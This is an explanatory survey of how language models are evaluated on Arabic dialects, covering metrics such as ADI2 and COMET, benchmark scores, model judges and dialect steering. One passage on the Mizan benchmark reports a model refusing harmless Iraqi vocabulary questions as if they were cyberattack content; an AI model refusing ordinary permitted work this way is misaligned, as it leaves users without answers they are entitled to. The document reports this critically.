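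COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It predicts how people would rate a new translation, using the source sentence and usually a reference. In principle it can recognise a good translation that shares few words with the reference. But Jon and colleagues found that it scored MSA higher than correct dialect, which they attribute to users being unable to specify the target language. Without a reference, COMET has no information that the request was for Egyptian, so a fluent MSA sentence counts as a good translation. Adding a dialect reference only partly corrected this. The training ratings may also contribute, since Aepli and colleagues warn that ratings of Standard German could bias such a metric towards standard spelling. A developer who chose a system by its COMET score could pick one that ignores the requested dialect.

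For translation between MSA and a dialect, Robinson and colleagues also score the untranslated source as if it were the translation. The two varieties share so many words that copying the source can score fairly well, so a model's score is evidence that it can translate between them only if it is higher than this baseline.

### Scoring whether a reply is in the right dialect

When a model answers an open question, there may be no reference at all. Robinson and colleagues therefore developed the ADI2 score, which measures whether a reply is in the requested dialect:

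ADI2 = P(the text is dialectal) × P(the text belongs to the requested country)

The first number comes from a program that rates dialectness from 0 (pure MSA) to 1 (fully dialectal). The second comes from a classifier that divides its probability among countries. The score uses both because the classifier does not separate MSA from dialect.

Suppose a user asks for Egyptian Arabic and the reply has a dialectness of 0.8. The classifier gives Egypt a probability of 0.6 and Sudan 0.3, so the ADI2 score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A reply almost entirely in MSA, with a dialectness of 0.05, could not score above 0.05, even if it were about Egypt.

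The regional variant adds the probabilities of all countries in the same region before multiplying. Egypt and Sudan both belong to the Nile Valley, so the reply in the example gets 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.72. This reduces the penalty for sentences that are correct in several countries. A perfect Syrian sentence that works equally well in Jordan and Palestine might get a probability of only a third for Syria, and so an ADI2 score of 0.33, but its regional score could be close to 1. But a Sudanese reply to an Egyptian also gets a high regional score.

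Running ADI2 on text by native speakers first would help show how high a score is realistic. ADI2 does not measure whether the reply is correct or relevant. A model could even score well by repeating a prompt written in dialect, so Robinson and colleagues deleted copies of the prompt before scoring.

### Human raters and model judges

Native speakers can recognise unusual spellings and judge meaning and dialect separately. In Jon and colleagues' study, EuroLLM-9B averaged 93.0 for accuracy in Egyptian Arabic but 36.4 for dialect, because it mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic. A model that wrote perfect Egyptian Arabic but got much of the meaning wrong could have the same mean score, 64.7. Robinson and colleagues used separate ratings for following the request, preserving the meaning, fluency and dialect.

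Raters need some protection from bias. Aepli and colleagues chose native speakers of the dialect and hid the reference from them so that they could not simply compare spellings. The main limitation is cost. Robinson and colleagues had three raters for two dialects and averaged their scores over 50 prompts per model, which is enough to reveal a model that writes the wrong variety but not to measure small differences between models reliably.

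A language model can rate far more text than people can. Jon and colleagues had GPT-5 nano score each translation from 0 to 100 and told it to subtract 50 points if the dialect was completely wrong. The scores agreed well with human ratings, but the comparison covered only four translation systems. The single score also combines accuracy and dialect, so a 50 could mean a perfect translation into the wrong dialect.

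Robinson and colleagues avoided model judges because they are less accurate in varieties with little training data. Using a model that may be weak in a dialect to measure how weak other models are risks circularity. Judges can also favour particular dialect labels. When Jon and colleagues asked models to name the dialect of human translations, Gemma 3 27B labelled noticeably more of them Lebanese than another model did, even when the translations were in other dialects. Testing a judge on human-written dialect in this way is an easy check to run before trusting it.

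### Which score suits which claim

For question answering, researchers would do best to publish the four counts in the first table, so that readers can calculate whichever gap they need. Fertility (tokens per word), tokenisation parity and information parity describe how a model processes a text, so they may help explain a gap but do not measure one.

| Claim | Suitable score | What to compare it with |
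|---|---|---|
| Dialect speakers get more wrong answers | Raw gap with its margin of error | The same questions in the standard variety |
| One model loses more of its ability than another | Loss above chance, with the raw gap beside it | The other model on the same questions |
| A model can answer in the standard variety but fails in dialect | Conditional loss | The conditional loss after harmless rewording |
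| The dialect itself causes the loss | Raw gap | The change in score after harmless rewording |
| One system translates into a dialect better than another | chrF over a whole test set, plus separate human ratings for meaning and dialect | The other system, and the copied source if that is MSA |
| A model replies in the requested dialect | ADI2 and its regional variant | The scores of text by native speakers |

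## How well models understand Arabic dialects

The fullest comparison comes from DIALECTALARABICMMLU, the exam questions that Altakrori and colleagues had translated into five dialects. They tested 19 open models, which anyone can download, on the 3,135 questions in English, MSA and each dialect. The models were small by current standards, with between 1.6 and 13 billion parameters. A model's answer was whichever of the four options it assigned the highest probability, so random guessing would score 25%.

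| Variety | Average accuracy | Raw gap to MSA | Loss above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.8% | | |
| MSA | 51.9% | | |
| Emirati | 49.8% | 2.1 points | 7.8% |
| Egyptian | 48.9% | 3.0 points | 11.2% |
| Saudi | 48.2% | 3.7 points | 13.8% |
| Syrian | 46.6% | 5.3 points | 19.7% |
| Moroccan | 45.0% | 6.9 points | 25.7% |
| Average of the five dialects | 47.7% | 4.2 points | 15.6% |

For Moroccan, the last column is (51.9 − 45.0) / (51.9 − 25), so the average model lost about a quarter of the advantage over guessing that it had in MSA. All 19 models scored lower in every dialect than in MSA, and chance cannot explain the same result in all 95 comparisons.

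Rewording alone is harder to rule out as a cause, because the researchers did not test a second MSA version. The relative loss was 13.3% for Moroccan and 4.0% for Emirati. The Emirati loss is not much more than the largest loss from paraphrasing alone in Chataigner and colleagues' study, so it could be mostly an effect of rewording.

The drop from English to MSA was much larger, at 10.9 points. Some of it may have little to do with Arabic, because the questions were originally written in English, several of the subjects are American, and models may have memorised the published English answers. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 4B also inflate the average, since they scored above 60% in English but only 38.0% and 31.2% in MSA. Without them, the drop from English to MSA is 8.7 points, and the average dialect gap is still 4.2 points.

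Qwen3 4B also shows why gaps are hard to interpret for models that score near chance. It lost 3.6 points between MSA and the dialects, about the same as Gemma 3 12B (3.9). But Qwen3 4B was only 6.2 points above chance in MSA, so it lost 58% of its above-chance score, compared with 10% for Gemma. If its MSA score had been one point lower or higher, that 58% would have been 50% or 64%. Arabic StableLM 1.6B had the smallest raw gap, 1.1 points, but it scored only 37.3% in MSA, so its score had little room to fall.

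### Larger models

Altakrori and colleagues later added two models from the Arabic-centred Jais-2 family but left them out of the averages. *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues, November 2026) reports a new run of the same questions that included Google's Gemma 4 31B.

| Model | Tested by | MSA | Five dialects | Raw gap | Loss above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-2 8B | Altakrori and colleagues | 59.0% | 55.3% | 3.7 points | 10.9% |
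| Jais-2 8B | Elsafty and colleagues | 53.2% | 49.4% | 3.8 points | 13.6% |
| Jais-2 70B | Altakrori and colleagues | 70.7% | 67.2% | 3.5 points | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Elsafty and colleagues | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.4 points | 6.4% |

The two results for Jais-2 8B differ by about six points in both MSA and dialect, presumably because the teams used different prompts and different methods of extracting the model's answers. The raw gap between MSA and dialect is nearly the same in both results. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even on identical questions, but gaps may be easier to compare.

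Larger models lose a smaller share of their ability in dialect, but the raw gap has shrunk much less. A dialect speaker using Gemma 4 31B would still get about 3.5 more wrong answers per hundred questions than someone asking in MSA (uncertainty range 2.6 to 4.2). The model's gaps were roughly 1.8 points in Saudi, 2.1 in Emirati, 2.9 in Egyptian, 4.0 in Syrian and 6.4 in Moroccan. The gap was smaller for translations that shared more words with MSA. Saudi did not fit this pattern among the 19 smaller models, and five dialects are too few to establish a rule.

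The gap between a model's accuracy in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and in dialect can shrink without the model understanding dialect any better. Elsafty and colleagues tested two versions of Jev, a system that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The gap fell from 4.6 points to 3.6 in the newer version, but dialect accuracy stayed at 81.1%. The gap narrowed because MSA accuracy dropped by about a point, and the difference between the versions was within the margin of error.

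The same study also tested Gemma 4 31B on Belebele, a reading test that requires little outside knowledge because each question comes with a passage containing the answer. The model answered 94.4% of the questions correctly in MSA, 92.0% in Egyptian, 88.1% in Moroccan and 86.3% in Mesopotamian Arabic, the variety of Iraq. It made more than twice as many errors in Mesopotamian as in MSA. When it sorted customers' banking requests by purpose, its accuracy fell from 75.9% in MSA to 71.5% in Palestinian. When it sorted sentences by topic, its accuracy fell by an average of only 0.8 points across eight dialects, perhaps because one or two familiar words are often enough to identify the topic. Elsafty and colleagues tested Gemma with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the gaps might be smaller with it on.

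### Identifying, naming and translating the dialect

Altakrori and colleagues also asked the 19 models which variety each question was in. With six options, guessing would score 16.7%. The models correctly identified 60.2% of the MSA questions but on average only 18.4% of the dialect ones, ranging from 37.3% for Egyptian to 5.8% for Emirati. CAMeL Tools, a software kit with a purpose-built dialect classifier, correctly identified 52.4% of the dialect questions after the researchers grouped its labels to match theirs.

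Some models favoured one label. Command R7B Arabic, for example, recognised 87.2% of the MSA questions and 0.5% of the Emirati ones. Many exam questions also contain too little dialect for even a native speaker to identify it with very high accuracy. A model may understand a dialect it cannot name. Emirati, for example, was the hardest dialect to identify but the easiest to answer questions in. Models that were better at identifying dialects tended to answer more dialect questions correctly, but the correlation was moderate (0.43) and, with only 19 models, not statistically significant.

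Telling the models the dialect did not help either. When the researchers added a phrase such as "in the Egyptian dialect" to the English instruction, accuracy fell by about 2 points on average. Much of the drop came from two Gemma 3 models. The 12B version lost 9.9 points and the 4B version 7.4, while the other 17 models lost an average of 1.2. This result concerns one way of wording a prompt and doesn't show that information about the dialect is harmful in general. The phrase was also ambiguous, since "questions about abstract algebra in the Egyptian dialect" could be read as a description of the subject.

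By contrast, Alharbi, Ezzini and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Sentiment Analysis in Arabic Dialects* that dialect-aware prompts consistently helped three models classify hotel reviews in Saudi and Moroccan Arabic as positive, neutral or negative. But they also trained the models further for the task, and the best result on Moroccan reviews came from a prompt in MSA. A dialect prompt is therefore worth testing on the specific model and task before use.

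Translating the dialect questions into English looked more promising. When Altakrori and colleagues did this with Google Translate, average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. Qwen3 4B gained 27.4 points and Mistral 7B gained 17.9, because both were far better in English than in any form of Arabic. The other 17 models gained 3.6 points on average. With MADLAD, an openly available translation model, average accuracy fell by 1.1 points, so the benefit depends on the translator.

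Translating the dialects into MSA raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. This was not a fair test of whether such translation helps, because the researchers translated the questions into English first and then into MSA, and each step could introduce errors. Direct translation might do better.

Translating the questions into English with Google Translate helped the models almost as much on MSA as on dialect, so the dialect gap barely narrowed. Average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 57.2% on the MSA questions and reached about 53.3% on the dialect questions. The gap shrank only from 4.2 points to 3.9, even though the models were now reading English in both cases. Google Translate may make more mistakes with dialect than with MSA. Or some dialect versions may have already lost part of the original meaning, in which case the measured gap partly reflects faults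 in the test.

### Local customs in MSA and dialect

Questions about local life are closer than exam questions to what people ask in dialect, but wrong answers to them are harder to interpret. The model may not have understood the dialect, or it may have understood the question but not known the custom. Asking about the same custom in both MSA and dialect helps to distinguish these causes.

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 Arab countries. Each conversation is written in both Modern Standard Arabic and the country's dialect, and the model has to pick the culturally appropriate reply from three options. About 40% of the conversations depend on customs specific to one country, and the rest involve more widely shared customs.

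| Model | Shared customs, MSA | Shared customs, dialect | Country-specific, MSA | Country-specific, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.4% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 91.7% |
| Hala 9B | 82.6% | 78.2% | 71.1% | 66.0% |
| SILMA 9B | 82.9% | 75.1% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.7% | 64.4% | 61.9% | 55.8% |

Hala 9B, an Arabic-centred model, scored four to five points lower when the conversation was in dialect rather than Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), and about twelve points lower when the custom was specific to one country. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, scored almost the same in dialect as in MSA, but in both they scored roughly four to six points lower on country-specific customs. Most of these two models' errors probably came from gaps in knowledge or judgement, since putting the conversation into MSA did not fix them.

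Two features of the test may inflate the models' scores. The translators worked from MSA, and Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge that traces of it remain in the dialect text. An OpenAI model also wrote the first drafts of the MSA conversations, which could favour GPT-5 even though native speakers revised the drafts.

Naming the country and region in the prompt helped some models here. Fanar 9B's score in dialect rose from 35.0% to 53.4%, while GPT-5's stayed at 94.8%. The country is relevant to which reply is appropriate, unlike the name of a dialect in an algebra question.

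### Saudi idioms

Multiple-choice questions can be easier to answer, because a model only has to recognise the right answer. *Beyond Fluency* describes a harder test, in which four models from 2026 had to explain Saudi expressions in their own words. Native Saudi experts wrote 31 questions in dialect. In one, the model had to explain what a brother wants when he says *azraq al-baqāla wa-taʿāl*. Word for word, this looks like "blue the grocery and come", but it means "dash to the shop and come back".

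Before seeing the models' answers, the experts divided each correct answer into separate points with different weights. They then read the answers and deducted marks for errors:

score = 100 × (marks earned − penalties) / maximum marks

A confident answer that is wrong in several ways can therefore score below zero.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Lowest score | Questions below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
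| Kimi K3 | 53.1% | 58.3% | −21.2% | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 52.6% | 61.5% | −44.8% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 | 50.7% | 54.2% | −6.2% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 55.2% | −24.2% | 4 |

The ranking means little because scores varied so much between questions that the margin of error for GPT-5.6 is about 12 points either way. The experts also tried out each question on a model beforehand and revised or dropped those it answered perfectly, so a mean score of 50% does not imply that the models misunderstand half of what Saudis say. The test also has no MSA version, so it cannot measure a dialect gap.

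Of the 466 errors that the scorers recorded, 119 were irrelevant additions, formatting faults, ignored instructions or garbled text, which have little to do with understanding Saudi Arabic. The largest category, "ambiguous framing", had 174 errors. It includes both misleading explanations and replies in the wrong register, so it mixes problems of understanding with problems of writing. It also relies heavily on the scorers' judgement, and the study reports no figures on how well they agreed. Only 52 errors were inventions, such as a meaning or origin that does not exist.

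Individual questions sometimes separate language from local knowledge, even though these categories do not. Misreading *azraq* as "blue" is a failure of language. Another question is about the *zubayriyya*, a type of traditional men's footwear. Kimi K3 scored 62% on it and GPT-5.6 scored −45%. A model could understand everyday Saudi conversation without ever having come across that word.

### Egyptian and Iraqi questions

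Researchers at the same company, Perle, had earlier used this method for Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, labelled each of 103 questions as mainly cultural or mainly linguistic:

| Model | Iraqi, cultural | Iraqi, linguistic | Egyptian, cultural | Egyptian, linguistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
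| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 32.5% | 66.8% | 95.2% |
| Muse Spark | −23.2% | −22.7% | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | −9.4% | −7.9% | 19.3% | 8.4% |

Gemini did clearly better on language than on culture in both countries, but Grok did worse on language in Egyptian Arabic. The cultural and linguistic questions were different, so one set may simply have been harder. The large difference between Egypt and Iraq is also unreliable, because Abdoli and colleagues found that their Egyptian experts graded more leniently than the Iraqi ones.

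The labels are not always clear-cut. One question labelled cultural asks what Iraqis call the 25,000- and 10,000-dinar banknotes, which are named after their colours, red and green. Muse Spark gave slang terms for other sums of money, attributed the names to inflation after 2003, and scored −70%. A correct answer required both a fact about Iraqi banknotes and two words of Iraqi slang, and it is impossible to tell which of the two the model lacked.

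### Mizan and the size of the Iraqi gap

The largest reported gap for recent models comes from *Mizan*, a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), both members of Iraq's national language-model team, tested 27 systems and found that most scored 14 to 18 points lower on the Iraqi part than on the MSA part. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in MSA and 84.4% in Iraqi, and Claude Opus 5 scored 100% and 82.0%.

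Most of this gap comes from differences between the tests rather than from dialect. The MSA score averages two multiple-choice tests, one of comprehension and one of knowledge. The Iraqi score averages two similar tests and a third, in which the model must extract details such as the sender, the date and the required action from a simulated official letter. All 27 systems scored between 32% and 56.4% on the letters. Typical errors were copying the whole letterhead instead of naming the office that issued the letter, and paraphrasing the required action instead of quoting it. These are failures to follow Iraqi administrative conventions under strict marking, and they are weak evidence of how well the models understand everyday Iraqi speech.

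The effect of the letters is easy to estimate. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each averaged 84.9% over the three Iraqi tests. Since neither can have scored above 56.4% on the letters, each must have averaged at least

(3 × 84.9 − 56.4) / 2 = 99.2%

on comprehension and knowledge. On the tests that resemble each other, the gap for these two models was therefore less than one point. Alseelawi and Aljumaily themselves note that real mistakes by leading models on these questions were rare. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest system, cannot have averaged more than about 76% on the same two tests, against 80% in MSA. Even that comparison is rough, because the MSA part had only 40 questions and they were not translations of the Iraqi ones.

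Alseelawi and Aljumaily also argue that models specialised in Arabic are really specialised in MSA, but their results do not show a particular weakness in dialect. Two of these models, SILMA 9B and ALLaM 7B, scored 63.2% and 64.7% on the Iraqi part, about ten points below Ministral 8B, a general model of similar size. They were also ten points below it in MSA, and both ran in a compressed form that can reduce quality.

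A more convincing finding concerns Claude Fable 5, which scored 100% in MSA but only 77.3% in Iraqi. In three separate runs, it refused to answer the same seven questions about ordinary words and expressions, including *hassa* ("now") and *khosh* ("good"). Anthropic's system classed them as prohibited content about cyberattacks. The model answered nearly all the other Iraqi comprehension questions correctly, and none of the other 26 systems refused any questions. If it had answered the seven correctly, it would have scored about 82% in Iraqi, the same as Claude Opus 5. A refusal is as useless to the user as a wrong answer, but teaching the model more dialect vocabulary would not necessarily prevent refusals. Developers would also have to check their safety filters on dialect text.

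## How well models write in Arabic dialects

A model can understand everything a user writes in Egyptian Arabic and still answer in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Robinson and colleagues reproduce a chat in which one of them wrote to GPT-4o in Egyptian, with a dialectness of 0.97, and got a sensible reply with a dialectness of 0.19. When the researcher asked for Egyptian, the next reply opened with three Egyptian words before returning to MSA. Two replies later, GPT-4o said, entirely in MSA, that it would continue in Egyptian. Its replies were not dialectal enough to satisfy the researcher until the seventh.

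Multiple-choice tests cannot reveal this problem, because the model never has to produce a dialect word. It can also miss a word in a question and work out the meaning from the rest, whereas when writing it has to choose a form for every word. An MSA form is nearly always available that is correct, intelligible and much more common in written text. Researchers therefore have to test writing separately from reading.

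### Asking for a dialect

Robinson and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 on the dialects of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Palestine, Sudan, Egypt, Algeria and Morocco. In one task, the models received a request in English that named the dialect for the answer, and in the other they received a request in dialect and were supposed to answer in the same dialect. The researchers made the dialect requests by inserting travel phrases, encyclopedia sentences, tweets or song lyrics into instructions such as "Write a story beginning with this line."

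The models did very badly on the English requests. Only GPT-4o had an ADI2 score (dialectness multiplied by the probability of the right country) above 0.13, and only for half of the dialects. Llama 3.1 8B, the Arabic-centred AceGPT and the three base models could not do the task at all.

Requests in dialect worked better, but almost all scores were below 0.5. Llama 3.1 8B, its base model and the base model of Command-R+ did best. GPT-4o was among the weaker models here, even though it was the best at following English requests. Most models scored below 0.2 even in Egyptian and Moroccan.

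Most of the failures were answers in MSA, not in the wrong dialect. ADI2 scores correlated closely with dialectness (0.99 for English requests and 0.91 for dialect ones), partly because ADI2 includes dialectness. But Robinson and colleagues also read through answers and found that the models wrote pure MSA by default and dialect only occasionally, for no reason that the researchers could detect. Requests in stronger dialect tended to get slightly more dialectal answers. Requests close to MSA almost never got a dialectal answer, while strongly dialectal ones sometimes did.

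Native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian rated GPT-4o and Command-R+ highly for meaning, fluency and following the request, but poorly for use of the dialect. Fluency did not fall noticeably in the more dialectal answers, so Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models write dialect fluently when they write it at all. The samples were small, though, so a modest drop in fluency could have gone unnoticed.

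The models also translated poorly between MSA and a dialect. Their translations were often further from the reference than the untranslated source was.

### Does post-training push models towards MSA?

Robinson and colleagues suspected that post-training favours formal Arabic, so they compared models before and after it. The base versions of Command-R and Command-R+ matched the user's dialect better than the post-trained versions did. But both versions of Llama 3.1 were among the best models in the test.

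Two pairs of models therefore support the claim, both from Cohere, where most of the researchers worked. The only pair from another developer does not support it. At most, the comparison suggests that some kinds of post-training favour MSA.

Even the Command result has another possible explanation. A base model continues text, so after a Moroccan tweet it may produce more Moroccan tweets or repeat the prompt. The ADI2 scores exclude copies of the prompt, but the human raters could still give credit for copied dialect. They found that the base model of Command-R+ wrote more dialect than the post-trained version, but with low fluency and often without doing what the user had asked. A cleaner experiment would post-train one base model twice, once on answers in MSA and once on the same answers in dialect.

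Command-R+ got higher ADI2 scores in both tasks and for every kind of text when Robinson and colleagues added five example requests with dialect answers to the prompt. Five examples are too few to teach a model a dialect, so they must mostly have brought out what it had already learned. The number of examples correlated more strongly with ADI2 for English requests (0.32) than for dialect requests (0.12), perhaps because a request in dialect already serves as an example.

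Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, offer more direct evidence of unused ability in two Arabic-centred models, ALLaM 7B and Fanar 9B. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers ran thousands of sentence pairs from the MADAR collection through the models, with one sentence of each pair in dialect and the other in MSA, and calculated the average difference:

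steering vector = average of (activations for dialect − activations for MSA)

They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations of one layer while the model was writing. This made the models write in dialect without further training, even when the request was in MSA. ALLaM needed the vector for only the first 10 to 20 tokens and then continued in dialect, whereas Fanar needed it throughout. One vector can hardly contain the vocabulary and grammar of a dialect, so the models must have learned most of that in training. In Moroccan, adding a larger multiple kept raising ADI2 but lowered another model's ratings of the text's quality.

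Robinson and colleagues call models "reluctant" to write dialect, meaning they can produce it but usually give MSA words a higher probability. The steering results support this view for ALLaM and Fanar but do not show what causes the preference. A model pre-trained on far more MSA than dialect would also favour MSA, and Elozeiri and colleagues themselves blame the scarcity of dialect data.

Post-training can also be designed to reward dialect. Gollapalli, Hakam and colleagues (2026), in *NUS-IDS at AMIYA/VarDial 2026*, used a dialect classifier to compile the preference data for further training. One risk is that a model learns to score well on the classifier by using a few conspicuous dialect words.

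### Translating into thirteen dialects

Al Kautsar and colleagues used their conversations from 13 Arab countries to test models on two writing tasks, as well as on choosing a culturally appropriate reply. The models translated the conversations between MSA and each country's dialect, and wrote the next line of a conversation in a named dialect.

An open model could be good at reading dialect and poor at writing it, or the reverse. Hala 9B chose the right reply in 73.3% of the dialect conversations, the best result of any open model. But when it translated from MSA into dialect, its output had an average dialectness of only 0.06, so it was practically still MSA. ALLaM 7B chose the right reply just 39.8% of the time, when guessing would give 33.3%. Yet it was the best open model at translating into dialect, with an average dialectness of 0.46, compared with 0.61 for the human translations.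 ALLaM's poor result on replies may be partly due to the method, which compared the probabilities of the three options instead of asking the model for an answer.

The next table gives results by country. The Hala figures are its accuracy in choosing a reply when the prompt named the country, combined here from separate results for country-specific and shared customs. The dialect marks are GPT-5's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well translations from MSA, including its own, used the right dialect.

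| Country | Hala 9B, right reply in MSA | Hala 9B, right reply in dialect | ALLaM 7B, dialect mark | GPT-5, dialect mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 79% | 74% | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Egypt | 78% | 77% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Jordan | 92% | 88% | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Lebanon | 80% | 73% | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Libya | 84% | 77% | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Morocco | 91% | 82% | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Palestine | 87% | 84% | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 87% | 85% | 3.3 | 4.6 |
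| Sudan | 82% | 72% | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Syria | 82% | 75% | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Tunisia | 75% | 64% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 79% | 77% | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Yemen | 69% | 62% | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Hala's accuracy fell by about ten points in Tunisian, Sudanese and Moroccan but by only about one in Egyptian and Saudi. With 239 to 290 conversations per country, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Yemen had the lowest accuracy in MSA as well as in dialect, so Yemeni customs probably caused much of Hala's difficulty there.

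ALLaM wrote fairly good Egyptian, was weaker in Levantine and Gulf dialects, and did worst in the dialects of North Africa, Sudan and Yemen. The source text was always Modern Standard Arabic, so poor understanding of the source does not explain these differences. ALLaM also scored higher for conveying the meaning in Algerian (4.4) than in Egyptian (3.9).

The marks GPT-5 gave its own translations into dialect deserve less trust. They averaged 4.5 overall, while its marks for the native speakers' translations averaged 3.9. Al Kautsar and colleagues had told the translators to avoid literal translation, which might have lowered their marks for meaning. That instruction should not have lowered their marks for dialect, but GPT-5 gave them 4.3 there and itself 4.7. The researchers compared GPT-5's marks with human ratings for a sample in four dialects, but only for meaning and fluency.

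Translation into MSA scored higher than translation into dialect. GPT-5 reached 43.4 BLEU into MSA and 27.6 into dialect, and ALLaM reached 40.5 and 19.6. Al Kautsar and colleagues warn that BLEU may exaggerate the difference. GPT-5's scores for translation into dialect ranged from 15.8 for Tunisian to 36.6 for Egyptian.

Further training on such conversations raised Gemma 2 9B's score for translation into dialect from 7.1 to 13.5 BLEU but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 5.8 to 4.6. Gemma's improved score was still well below what ALLaM achieved without this training.

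### When the judge and the labeller disagree

In the next-line writing task, GPT-5 again rated quality, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–1. They also used GlotLID, a program that identifies languages and dialects, to count how often a line got the label expected for the country. GPT-5 rated its own lines 0.956 on average, but GlotLID gave only 45.4% of them the expected label.

| Country | GPT-5, judge's mark | GPT-5, expected label | ALLaM 7B, judge's mark | ALLaM 7B, expected label |
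|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 0.97 | 99% | 0.80 | 66% |
| Egypt | 0.96 | 91% | 0.87 | 82% |
| Tunisia | 0.96 | 89% | 0.76 | 60% |
| Syria | 0.95 | 73% | 0.82 | 55% |
| Lebanon | 0.96 | 73% | 0.85 | 66% |
| Palestine | 0.97 | 61% | 0.85 | 41% |
| Jordan | 0.97 | 55% | 0.89 | 43% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.96 | 51% | 0.86 | 58% |
| Algeria | 0.96 | 5% | 0.82 | 5% |
| Libya, Sudan, United Arab Emirates, Yemen | 0.92–0.95 | 0% | 0.74–0.80 | 0% |

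The zeros are almost certainly a fault of the measurement. GPT-5, ALLaM and Gemma 2 9B all scored exactly 0% in the same four countries, and Al Kautsar and colleagues explain that GlotLID's labels do not match their list of countries. Excluding those four countries, GlotLID gave about two-thirds of GPT-5's lines the expected label.

Algeria probably has a similar problem. When the researchers accepted any label from the right region, 92.9% of GPT-5's lines for the North African countries passed, so GlotLID must have labelled most of the Algerian lines as a neighbouring country's dialect. Many sentences are valid in several Levantine countries, which may also explain some of the misses in Jordan and Palestine.

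The judge may still be wrong. It gave GPT-5 nearly the same score in every dialect, and it scored GPT-5 above Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.956 against 0.924), although GlotLID found the expected dialect more often in Gemini's lines (50.5% against 45.4%). Without ratings by native speakers, there is no good way to tell which of the two writes better dialect. The evidence is clearer for Hala 9B, which did much worse on both measures. The judge gave it 0.61, and GlotLID found the expected dialect in only 1.6% of its lines.

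### Naming the dialect in a translation request

Jon and colleagues tested how much it helps to name the dialect. They had models translate MADAR's English sentences into MSA and 15 dialects. One version of the prompt asked for a translation into "Arabic", and the other named the variety, such as "Egyptian Arabic". These are the BLEU scores of GPT-4.1 mini:

| Variety | "Arabic" | Variety named | Change |
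|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 6.0 | 23.6 | +17.6 |
| Syrian | 4.8 | 20.8 | +16.0 |
| Palestinian | 5.4 | 20.9 | +15.5 |
| Jordanian | 5.7 | 20.7 | +15.0 |
| Lebanese | 3.3 | 14.0 | +10.7 |
| Iraqi | 5.9 | 14.6 | +8.7 |
| Sudanese | 11.1 | 19.3 | +8.2 |
| Moroccan | 3.2 | 10.6 | +7.4 |
| Qatari | 6.6 | 14.0 | +7.4 |
| Yemeni | 8.5 | 15.6 | +7.1 |
| Libyan | 6.4 | 13.4 | +7.0 |
| Saudi | 9.5 | 16.1 | +6.6 |
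| Tunisian | 2.6 | 7.6 | +5.0 |
| Algerian | 7.0 | 11.6 | +4.6 |
| MSA | 16.6 | 16.4 | −0.2 |
| Omani | 21.0 | 18.6 | −2.4 |

Naming MSA made almost no difference, presumably because the model already writes MSA when asked only for "Arabic". The scores for "Arabic" therefore mostly measure how close each set of human translations is to MSA. This explains the Omani result, because MADAR's Omani sentences come from Muscat, which Bouamor and colleagues found to be the closest to MSA of all 25 cities. An MSA translation already matches many of the words in those sentences. When the prompt asks for Omani, the model probably replaces some of those words with dialect ones that the Muscat translator did not use, and the score drops. The new translation may be just as good, or more typical of Omani speech, but nobody rated the Omani output by hand.

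The gains were largest in Egyptian and most Levantine dialects, and smaller in the other North African dialects. The Tunisian score nearly tripled but was still the lowest. Scores for different varieties are not strictly comparable, however. If they were, GPT-4.1 mini would be better at Egyptian than at MSA, which is unlikely.

The dialect named in the prompt had little effect on some models. EuroLLM 9B wrote mostly MSA, and Nile-Chat 12B always wrote Egyptian or Sudanese, as its developers had intended. Both would be of little use to a user in Morocco, but the remedies differ because Nile-Chat already writes dialect and only lacks Moroccan.

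The strongest rival to GPT-4.1 mini was the Arabic-centred Jais-2 70B. Jais-2 scored 51.8 chrF over all sentences combined, against 44.8 for GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-4.1 mini came first on more of the test sets (16 against 14). Jais-2 must therefore have had a large lead on some of the bigger sets. It may have learned those dialects especially well, or its training data may have included the test sentences.

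### Right meaning, wrong dialect

Jon and colleagues also counted the errors in the Egyptian translations that they rated by hand, 100 from each of four models:

| Model | Accuracy | Dialect | Errors of meaning | Errors of dialect | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-2 70B | 94.6 | 98.5 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.3 | 96.0 | 17 | 7 | 28 |
| Command-R | 93.4 | 86.8 | 26 | 37 | 69 |
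| EuroLLM 9B | 93.0 | 36.4 | 13 | 69 | 94 |

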